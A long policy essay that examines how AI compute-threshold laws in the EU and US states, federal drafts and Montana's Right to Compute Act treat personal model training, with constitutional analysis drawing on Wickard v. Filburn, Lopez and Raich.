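# Can the law separate personal computing from industrial-scale AI development?

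## What would the law have to tell apart?

Some governments now attach legal duties to an artificial intelligence (AI) model once the amount of arithmetic computers do to train it passes a set threshold. These rules target frontier training, meaning training at or near the largest scale of the day, done by a few companies in large data centres. But a gaming computer does the same arithmetic on a related kind of chip, so anyone who writes such a rule has to decide how to treat personal computing, meaning the computing that individuals do for their own purposes on machines they own or rent. Legislators have met this problem before in laws on exports, encryption, firearms, drugs and radio, which all restrict an activity but exempt some private or small-scale part of it.

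### A bedroom and a data centre

Akhmetzhanov and Park (2026) illustrate the home end of the range in *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs*. They used one Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer GPU (a graphics processor that individuals buy, mainly for games), to adapt small language models to particular tasks. In one run, they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned, to classify sentences as favourable or unfavourable. After 22 minutes, it was right 96% of the time, and the card had used about 130 watt-hours, as much as a 100-watt bulb uses in an hour and twenty minutes. Other tasks were more personal, such as predicting how a particular user would rate a product from that user's past reviews. People may well prefer to do such tasks at home, where the data never leaves the machine.

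At the other end, a company builds a leading model from scratch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at roughly 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware alone. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

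The hard cases lie between personal computing and industrial-scale AI development: a student who rents eight data-centre chips for a weekend, a three-person start-up, or several thousand gamers who link their graphics cards over the internet to train one model.

### Training, fine-tuning and running

A model begins as a large array of parameters with no useful values. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a process in which a computer repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computation and gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model for a narrower purpose. It usually takes about 1% as much computation as pre-training, though Heim and Koessler cite a case at around 14%. Running the model, called inference, means giving it a question and getting an answer.

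People who train models at home almost always start with a model that someone else has pre-trained. Companies and universities publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and the home user does a small amount of further training. The 22-minute run left the original 1.7 billion parameters fixed and trained about 6.4 million new ones.

Model size is becoming a less reliable way to tell personal computing from industrial-scale AI development. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter before counting the intermediate results, so a model of 8 billion parameters needs 128 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090 graphics card has 24. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) describes a system that keeps most of the model outside the card and moves it through one layer at a time. The system can fine-tune models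 of more than 123 billion parameters on a single RTX 4090. A legal threshold based on model size could therefore apply to people working on their own computers at home.

Running a model to produce a single answer takes far less computation than training it, but a popular service produces millions of answers, and over the model's life these can take more computation in total than the training did. A rule about training doesn't apply to running a model, whether at home or in a data centre.

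### Speed and total

Engineers measure the arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with decimals. The total used to train a model is its training compute. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

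A chip's speed multiplied by its running time gives the total number of operations it performs, counted in FLOP. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second at its peak. In one week at that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 19 followed by 19 zeros. The same chip would need about ten thousand years at peak speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that has served as a legal threshold. A hundred thousand of them would get there in a little over five weeks, if coordinating them took no time. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about five times 10²⁶ FLOP.

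The total amount of computation is the same however the work is divided between machines and weeks. This makes it a fair measure across very different hardware, and also lets people split the work up.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the AI work that one Nvidia H100 can do. Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus site at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026. This figure describes the site's capacity, not its actual use. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than twenty times in a month, but the same site could spend that month answering customers' questions instead. A threshold in FLOP/s therefore applies to owning a machine, while a threshold in FLOP applies to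 something a person does with it.

The main reason to regulate total compute is that it tracks a model's ability. As developers use more compute, along with more data and parameters, a model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly, and its practical skills tend to improve, though less regularly. Developers can also estimate the total before they start. Heim and Koessler accept that total compute is an imperfect proxy for danger and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

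The law would also have to specify which computing counts toward a model's total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning adds little to the total and many people repeatedly fine-tune the same model. Yet fine-tuning and similar refinements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If the law counted all the compute that ever went into a model and attributed it to whoever last modified the model, a home user who spent 22 minutes fine-tuning a very large open-weight model would be treated as having carried out a frontier training run.

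### Five ways to leave something out

Lawyers call the exempted part of an activity a carve-out. Imagine a town that requires a licence to bake bread, and a council that would rather not bother people in their kitchens. It could draw the carve-out in any of five ways:

- By amount. Nobody needs a licence for fewer than fifty loaves a week.
- By purpose. Bread for the baker's own table is exempt, however many loaves that takes.
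- By who acts. Private individuals may bake freely and companies may not.
- By kind of object. Ovens below a certain size fall outside the rule, whoever owns them.
- By place. Baking in a private home is exempt.

The first of these, when it covers only amounts too small for the law to bother with, is a *de minimis* rule.

For computing, the equivalents would be a threshold in FLOP, a clause on personal use, and exemptions for individuals, consumer GPUs and computing at home. On both the 22-minute run and New Carlisle, all five tests give the same result as one another. They give different results for the student with eight rented chips, who passes the first three as an individual working on a small scale for private reasons, but fails the last two because the chips are data-centre hardware in somebody else's building. A company that filled a warehouse with gaming cards would pass the consumer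 GPU test and could fail the other four. Most real statutes combine two or more of these kinds of test, which closes some gaps but makes the law harder to read.

### Numbers and standards

A law can define an exemption by amount, usually with a number, or by purpose, usually with a phrase such as "personal use" that somebody has to interpret. Legal theorists call the first kind a rule and the second a standard. Parchomovsky and Stein (2016) illustrate the difference with a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour and a ban on driving at "an excessive speed".

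*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. Rules typically cost more to write because the legislator must work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to follow and enforce because each person must guess what they require and a court must then decide after the event. People are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. This favours numerical rules where many people face the same question, as the millions of people who own graphics cards would.

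Some harmless conduct will fall above any numerical threshold and some harmful conduct below it, a problem Kaplow discusses as over- and under-inclusiveness. Anyone who wants to avoid the law can also stop just short of the number. A standard is harder to avoid this way, because a company gains little by splitting up its work if a court will ask what the work was for. But under a standard, a man who fine-tunes a model on his own letters cannot look up whether it is still personal use if he gives a copy to his sister, sells one for ten dollars, or posts it online and a million strangers download it.

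Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold is harder to dodge than most numbers, because a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker and so less dangerous model. I̶n̶ ̶o̶n̶e̶ ̶

respect they are right: trimming the total defeats the purpose. It does not help against a developer who uses the full amount and books it under several headings. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns of this, and reports proposals to monitor computing below the threshold as well, so as to spot people who split their work or farm it out.

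### Splitting and adding up

Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company plans a run of 3 × 10²⁴. It trains the model for 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, stops, saves it, and starts a "new" run from the saved copy. After four such runs it has the model it wanted, and no single run exceeded the threshold. Splitting a large activity into pieces that each fall below a legal threshold is called structuring.

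Suppose ten thousand hobbyists want the same model. Each contributes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about eleven days' work for one A100, and together they also reach 3 × 10²⁴. This is called pooling, which means combining the exempt amounts of many people or machines into one large effort. People can pool compute without meaning to evade the law, and each member here uses less than one three-thousandth of the threshold.

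An aggregation rule adds separate amounts of compute together before comparing the total with the threshold. If the law counted all the compute that went into one model, both efforts would come to three times the limit. The company would be the obvious party to hold responsible for its model, but the rule doesn't establish whether the hobbyists' organiser, if there is one, or all ten thousand hobbyists should have applied for the licence.

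American banking law both counts related cash transactions together and bans splitting them to avoid a report. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Somebody could still spread the deposits over two weeks, so a separate provision bans structuring. The Code's definition of structuring covers any number of days and banks, but only where the person acts "for the purpose of evading" the report. Both provisions rely on a bank that sees the transactions and can identify the customer, and no institution does the same for a graphics card at home.

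### Five tests for a line

A line between personal computing and frontier training has to serve several purposes, and it may serve one well but fail at another.

1. Does it give ordinary people certainty? A person should be able to tell before starting, without a lawyer, whether the law applies.

2. Does it catch what it aims at? Danger and scale do not always go together. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recalls MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that researchers turned round to look for the most toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, and a threshold set for frontier training would never have touched it.

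3. Does it survive pooling? If ten thousand exempt people can lawfully build together what none of them could lawfully build alone, the carve-out may swallow the rule.

4. Does it survive technical progress? Only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time that article appeared. Better training methods push the other way, since they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. A fixed number can therefore come to cover more and more harmless projects while missing more and more capable models.

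5. Can officials enforce it without searching homes? Cloud companies already record chip-hours in order to bill their customers, and a site that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. A 130-watt-hour training run in a bedroom leaves no trace that anyone outside could tell from an evening of video games.

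## What do AI laws already leave alone?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor any American law on frontier models imposes obligations on a person who fine-tunes a small model at home and keeps it there. The AI Act has several written exemptions, most of which depend on what a person does with the model. American legislators have mostly set thresholds far above what any individual could reach.

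### Users and trainers in Europe

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. A *deployer* uses an AI system. A *provider* develops a system or model and puts it on the market, or puts a system into service, under its own name. Article 2(10) exempts individuals who use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity" from the deployers' duties. The exemption covers a woman who asks a chatbot to plan her garden or runs an open-weight model on her own graphics card for personal use. But it applies only to deployers, so it would not cover her as the maker of a model.

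Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that happen before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, fall only on providers who place one on the market. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on his own letters and keeps the result on his own machine has placed nothing on the market, so he has none of those duties, however much compute he used. A separate exemption for scientific research, in Article 2(6), would probably not help him, since it covers only models that exist solely for that purpose.

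In theory, a person could become a provider under the Act by building a tool for personal use, because the Act treats a finished *system* (a model plus the software around it) as "put into service" when its maker starts using it, and Article 2(10) does not mention providers. In practice, the heavy duties apply to listed high-risk uses such as sorting job applicants or scoring credit, which few people do as a hobby.

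Publishing the model could change his position. Placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Whether a free upload to a model-sharing site is commercial depends on the case. The *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's 2022 handbook on product law, advises that occasional supplies by hobbyists should in principle not count as commercial. That advice is more helpful to a man who posts one model than to somebody who posts one every week and takes donations.

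If he does count as a supplier, the amount of computation used to train his model also matters. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose when its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The figure is only an indication, and a model above it that does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count as general-purpose. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about a year to do that much computation, so a student who rents eight of them for a weekend would do less than a hundredth of it.

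Under Article 53(2), providers of open-source models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under the guidelines, a licence that allows only non-commercial use does not count as open-source, so a hobbyist who picks one because the project is a hobby loses the exemption.

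None of the relief applies to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider whose model exceeds that threshold may argue that it poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

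Some home users modify a large model that someone else developed. Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This keeps the original developer's compute from counting against the home user. If the original figure isn't available, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk.

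Fine-tuning usually takes 1% or so of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. Even at the card's top speed, the 22-minute run on an RTX 4090 used at most about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than a third of 10²³. This provision helps people who train at home and want to share the result more than any other European provision does, because nearly all of them start from someone else's pre-trained model.

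### The order that counted machines

The American figure of 10²⁶ FLOP comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained models using more computation than that. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

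A second test applied to hardware, whether or not anyone was training on it. Owners had to report a computing cluster that met three conditions:

- its machines stood together in a single data centre;
- networking of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them;
- their theoretical top speed reached 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the order described about 100,000 of them in one place. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under twelve days. The order included the networking condition because chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly, while unrelated web servers in the same building have less need of such fast links.

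Only companies had to report models, but both companies and individuals had to report clusters, so a private person who owned 100,000 H100s would have had to report them. Ten thousand gamers who linked their graphics cards would not have had to report, because the cards would not have been in one data centre, their combined speed would have been too low, and a one-gigabit home connection is a hundred times too slow. Under the same conditions, a company could have split its chips between two data centres, each just below 10²⁰ operations per second, and reported neither.

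Meta's Prometheus site, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, is now more than seven times as fast as the cluster described in the order.

### Three states, one number

The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is still in use, although the order is no longer in force. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more compute than that, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same month, but its audits and heaviest duties don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

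SB 53 counts the original training run together with the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a company can't stay below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by calling part of the training a refinement. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. That leaves out somebody who downloads a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it at home, which is roughly the effect of the one-third rule in Europe. The statute does not spell out whether someone who organises a training run on volunteers' machines has "used" their compute.

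SB 53 does not exempt individuals as such, but the cost of training keeps them outside its scope. Reaching the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, or around $140 million at an assumed rent of two dollars an hour.

A person who did spend that much would have fewer duties than a large company. California requires every frontier developer to publish a report on a new frontier model when releasing it, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

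Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act applied to labs that spent at least $100 million on training, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It also covered models made by distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended law uses revenue instead, as California's does. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences between the two laws minor but meaningful. The switch to revenue makes no practical difference to individuals, but a start-up with large investors and few customers may prefer it.

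Illinois added annual outside audits for the leading labs. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed a similar requirement but later dropped it after heavy industry lobbying. The Illinois audits increase the leading labs' duties without extending them to smaller developers. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law is not aimed at the AI tools that most companies build or customise for themselves.

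Another California law, AB 2013, has no threshold that would exempt hobbyists. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) to post a summary of their training data. It applies to systems that the public in California can use, including free ones, and it counts anyone who substantially modifies a system, for instance by fine-tuning it, as a developer. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home in California and puts it online for anyone to use may therefore have to post a summary, even though SB 53 requires nothing of them. Writing the summary is perhaps an afternoon's work, but the requirement applies to far more people than the frontier laws do.

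### What Congress has drafted

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte objected that AB 2013 has no size threshold and so reaches open-source developers (*Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). Their draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have overridden AB 2013 and moved the rules in the three state frontier laws to the federal level.

The federal draft would also have exempted small developers more openly than the states do. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the states use revenue only to identify *large* frontier developers, while the federal draft required revenue above $50 million for anyone to count as a frontier developer. That test would exempt almost every individual, a pool of volunteers with no income, and a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet on sale, no matter how much compute they used.

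In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill has revenue tiers of $50 million and $5 billion, according to PRIA, a service that summarises bills. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, also lists thresholds for compute and spending. A spending threshold could cover a laboratory that hasn't sold anything yet. Another cosponsor, Scott Franklin, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting to focus only on a "handful of companies".

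By early December 2026 Congress had three stronger proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

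The three proposals would apply at different stages, which matters to anyone who trains a model without releasing it. MONITOR would require approval before release, so a person who kept a model at home would not need it. The SAFE AI draft would have government evaluators test models before a company uses them, even internally. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow or restrict the "inputs to the development of frontier models", a phrase that could well include compute. Such limits would apply to training itself, even if the model were kept private.

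Such rules would spare individuals only if their definition of a frontier model excluded the models individuals work on. The SAFE AI sponsors present their bill as one for frontier labs, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, gives no compute or revenue threshold and mentions no exemption for small developers. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model could therefore be liable if the law counts them as its developer.

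In October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticised a bill, drafted by the AI company Anthropic, that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about start-ups, because at the rent assumed earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded young company can already pay. Individuals are much further from being able to pay that, but a fixed threshold becomes cheaper to reach every year as the price of computing falls.

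### The laws side by side

| Law | Measure | Threshold | Effect on an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute and type of output | 10²³ FLOP, as an indication | None if the model stays private; a fine-tuner becomes a provider only by adding more than a third of the original compute |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Cumulative training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None in practice, because of cost |
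| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training compute; speed, networking and location of a cluster | 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for biological data); 10²⁰ FLOP/s | None in practice, though the cluster duty included individuals |
| California SB 53 | The developer's training compute; revenue | 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million | None in practice; no exemption for individuals as such |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
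| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Training compute; revenue for the heavier duties | 10²⁶ FLOP | None in practice |
| California AB 2013 | Offering generative AI to the public | None | May have to post a summary of training data, even for a free model |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | Compute, revenue and spending | Revenue tiers of $50 million and $5 billion | None expected, because of the revenue floor |

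### Protection or by-product

Imagining lower compute thresholds helps distinguish deliberate protections from side effects. If legislators lowered every threshold to 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single A100 can reach in about four days, Article 2(10) would still protect private users in Europe, and someone who kept a model to himself would still not have placed it on the market. The one-third rule would still protect most fine-tuning, as long as the limit remained a share of the original model's training compute. In California, a hobbyist who trained a small general-purpose model from scratch would become a frontier developer and would have to publish a report before releasing it. Low revenue would exempt the hobbyist from the risk framework and the other duties of large developers, but not from that report.

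By this test, the state carve-outs for individuals are by-products. The revenue tiers show that legislators meant to spare smaller companies, and individuals benefit because they are smaller still. The federal revenue floors are deliberate, but their sponsors, too, were thinking of businesses. Europe's position is mixed. The Commission wrote the one-third rule with people who modify models in mind, and Article 2(10) explicitly concerns private life. But the exemption that matters most to somebody who trains a model at home and keeps it comes from the older European product law on which the Act builds, which mainly regulates what people supply to others.

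The protection these laws give personal computing is easy to lose because it is a by-product of their thresholds, and an official can change a number without naming anyone who would be affected. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027 and recommend any changes to the legislature. The review must consider whether people can tell, before they start training, that the law applies to them. This is the closest SB 53 comes to protecting amateurs on purpose. Changes in California may spread, since New York and Illinois adopted so much of the law. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI policy nationally and abroad.

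The July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would authorise the regulator to *increase* the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. Officials could use that power to exempt developers as computing grew cheaper, but they would need some other authority or a new act of Congress to cover smaller ones.

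## Is there a right to compute?

A legislature can repeal an exemption as easily as it granted one, unless another law requires it to leave private computing alone. Supporters of a "right to compute" want such a law. Montana passed one in April 2025, becoming the first US state to do so, according to MultiState's bulletin *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The US Constitution does not name a right to compute, and since 1942 the Supreme Court has let Congress regulate even some crops people grow at home for their own use.

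### Montana's test

In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature found that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression also cover a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, including "computational resources". The act therefore requires any restriction on privately owning or using such resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

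That wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights. The government must identify an aim of the highest importance and show that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. For most economic regulation, the legislature needs only a reasonable ground for acting.

The Act lists four aims that count as compelling: requiring risk policies where AI controls critical infrastructure, dealing with fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances that data centres cause. The list is open, so a court could accept others. An earlier version of the bill's title mentioned "shutdown capabilities" for AI that runs critical infrastructure. The enacted version requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator may write after the system is running.

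The Act binds the state, its counties and its cities, but not the federal government. One clause provides that nothing in the Act may be read to pre-empt federal laws, and a state could not override a valid federal law anyway.

Even within Montana, the protection may be weaker than it looks, because the Act is an ordinary statute. A county that restricts computing must meet the Act's requirements, but a later legislature could repeal the Act or write an exception. The finding about fundamental rights would stop that legislature only if Montana's courts agreed that the state constitution contains a right to compute.

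### From a laptop to a data centre

The Act defines computational resources to include any "tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure", digital or analogue, that help people compute, store or send information. Its examples include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and cryptography. Read literally, the definition covers a laptop, a slide rule and a data centre with 100,000 H100 GPUs.

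The Act has no FLOP threshold, revenue limit or personal-use clause. It mentions data centres by name only in the provision on nuisances. A student who rents eight chips for a weekend is probably protected too, since the Act covers restrictions on use by an owner "or invitees". However, a court would have to decide whether a cloud customer is an invitee.

Suppose Montana nevertheless required a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The state would have to defend the licence as the least restrictive way to prevent some grave harm. It could point to the Act's preamble, which acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. If the state set the threshold at 10²⁰ FLOP instead, it would have to justify licensing a four-day project on a single A100, and it would probably lose. The Act therefore gives a state that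 wants to regulate frontier training a strong reason to set the threshold well above personal computing, although the Act sets no threshold itself.

If a statute made unlicensed training a crime, the state could argue that the training was no longer "for lawful purposes" and that the Act did not apply. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would exempt every such ban from the Act, but the text does not settle the point.

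### New Hampshire and Ohio

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, adopted a model Right to Compute Act in August 2025. Ohio legislators had introduced a similar bill that summer. New Hampshire's version, HB 1124, reached a Senate vote in May 2026 but did not become law. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists its status as "interim study", which means that legislators set it aside for further examination.

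The New Hampshire bill rested on privacy as well as property and expression, according to the text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). Privacy suits personal computing better than the other two do. A company can claim property in a data center as readily as a person can in a graphics card, but it would have trouble arguing that the data center is part of anyone's private life.

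New Hampshire legislators had also been considering a constitutional amendment, which would be much stronger than Montana's Act because a later legislature could not repeal it by an ordinary vote.

### For builders, or for landlords?

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argues for these laws in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Barkley says computers amplify human thought, as the abacus did, so limits on computing limit what people can think and build. States already punish fraud and harassment, and Barkley thinks they should keep punishing harmful conduct and leave general-purpose tools alone. Barkley also expects rules aimed at conduct to remain useful longer than technical mandates that write today's assumptions into law.

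Barkley points out that a right to compute would not prevent regulation, because a state could still regulate if its reason were good enough. ALEC says the right moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. This matters most when there is little evidence about a new model's danger, because uncertainty that would favour the legislature under an ordinary statute favours the computer's owner under Montana's.

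Barkley's main American example of overreach is Executive Order 14110, with its "arbitrary computational thresholds". But no hobbyist came close to those thresholds. California's AB 2013 would have been a better example, because it has no threshold and can apply to hobbyists.

Right-to-compute laws may mainly shield data centres, since American states restrict very little of what people do with AI on their own computers, while data centres face growing opposition. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026), who tracks data-centre bills for an environmental justice group, counted almost 400 new ones in twelve months. Only about 11% of the bills in the 2026 sessions offered new or larger incentives to build, down from 32% in his earlier survey. If a Montana county blocked a data centre, the developer could argue that the county had restricted the use of computational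 resources and must meet the strict test.

Supporters can reply that the Act expressly lets governments act against nuisances from data centres, such as noise at night. That would be less help to a county worried about electricity bills, which nuisance law does not normally address. Supporters also say openly that they want data centres built. Barkley argues that states with such laws will compete better for the projects, jobs and grid upgrades that AI brings. The suspicion is therefore partly right, because although the Act protects home users and data centres in the same words, data centre operators face more restrictions and have more money to challenge them in court.

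### Filburn's wheat

Congress can pass laws only under powers listed in the Constitution. One lets it regulate commerce among the states, and another lets it pass laws that are "necessary and proper" to carry out its other powers. Something a person makes and uses at home might seem to fall outside both powers.

Roscoe Filburn, who kept a small farm in Ohio, argued that Congress had no power over wheat that never left his farm. A 1938 federal law limited how much wheat each farmer could plant, in order to keep prices up. Officials allotted Filburn 11.1 acres for his 1941 crop, but he sowed 23. The extra land yielded 239 bushels, for which he owed a penalty of $117.11. He usually sold part of his wheat and used the rest for animal feed, flour for his family and seed.

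In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Congress may regulate the price of wheat that crosses state lines.
2. A farmer who eats his own wheat buys less of other people's, and may sell his own if the price rises. Either way, he affects the market.
3. One farmer's effect is trivial.
4. The effect of all such farmers together is not. The amount of wheat that farms used themselves varied by more than 20% of average production.
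5. Congress may therefore limit every one of them, without proving that any particular farmer's wheat made a difference.

This is a kind of aggregation rule with an unusual purpose. The Court added up the wheat of unconnected farmers to see whether Congress had any power over them, whereas a bank adds up one customer's deposits to see whether that customer has crossed a threshold.

The wheat law had a *de minimis* rule, which exempted crops of less than 200 bushels when Filburn planted. Congress chose to exempt the smallest growers, and the Court did not suggest that the Constitution required it to.

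### Six cannabis plants

For half a century after *Wickard*, the Court did not strike down any federal law because the activity it regulated was too local for the commerce power to reach. Then, in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), it struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools. The majority reasoned that carrying a gun was not an economic activity, and that if Congress could regulate it by adding up its remote effects on the economy, Congress could regulate anything.

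*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) tested how far that limit went. California allowed patients to use cannabis on a doctor's recommendation, and Diane Monson grew six plants at home for her back pain. County deputies concluded that she was obeying state law, but federal agents seized and destroyed the plants after a three-hour stand-off. Monson sued together with Angel Raich. Neither woman bought or sold cannabis, and Raich's carers grew hers free of charge.

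They lost by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, treated growing cannabis as economic because it produces a commodity with a large, though illegal, interstate market. Home-grown cannabis could end up in that market, and officers could not easily tell a patient's plants from a dealer's. The Court asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that home growing substantially affected the market, not whether it actually did.

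Monson and Raich pointed out that the wheat law had exempted small farms, while the drug law exempted nobody. The majority agreed but held that this made no difference. Justice Antonin Scalia, who voted with the majority for his own reasons, thought Congress could regulate even non-economic local activity if a wider regulatory scheme would otherwise fail. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, warning that if Congress could regulate Monson and Raich's conduct, it could regulate "virtually anything".

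Monson's case also shows that Montana's Act would not protect someone who trained models at home in breach of a federal ban. California law allowed her to grow her plants, but federal agents still destroyed them.

### From plants to training runs

If Congress required a license to train any general-purpose model, even for individuals, a woman who fine-tuned a small model in her bedroom for 22 minutes might go to court. She could argue that she had sold nothing and that the model had never left her computer.

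The government would argue that training a personal AI model affects interstate commerce. Companies sell access to AI models across state lines, and someone who trains her own has less need to buy it. Her one training run makes no measurable difference to that market, but millions of people own graphics cards that could also train models. Congress could therefore regulate all such training, including hers, as it did with homegrown wheat.

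The argument from leakage is stronger for models than it was for cannabis. Cannabis has to be physically carried to another state, while a model's owner can post it online in minutes. An official who examined the file could not tell whether its owner would share it. The government could also argue that a licensing scheme for large training runs would fail unless it covered small ones too, because exempt hobbyists might pool their machines.

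Her best reply is *Lopez*. Adapting a model to one's own letters looks more like keeping a diary than growing a crop, and if the activity is not economic, the government cannot simply add up its effects. But *Raich* defined economic activity broadly enough to include producing something that other people sell, and other people sell trained models. She could also argue that a law covering a 130-watt-hour run has no sensible connection with the danger of frontier training. That is a good argument against passing the law, but a court would reject it if the law had a rational basis.

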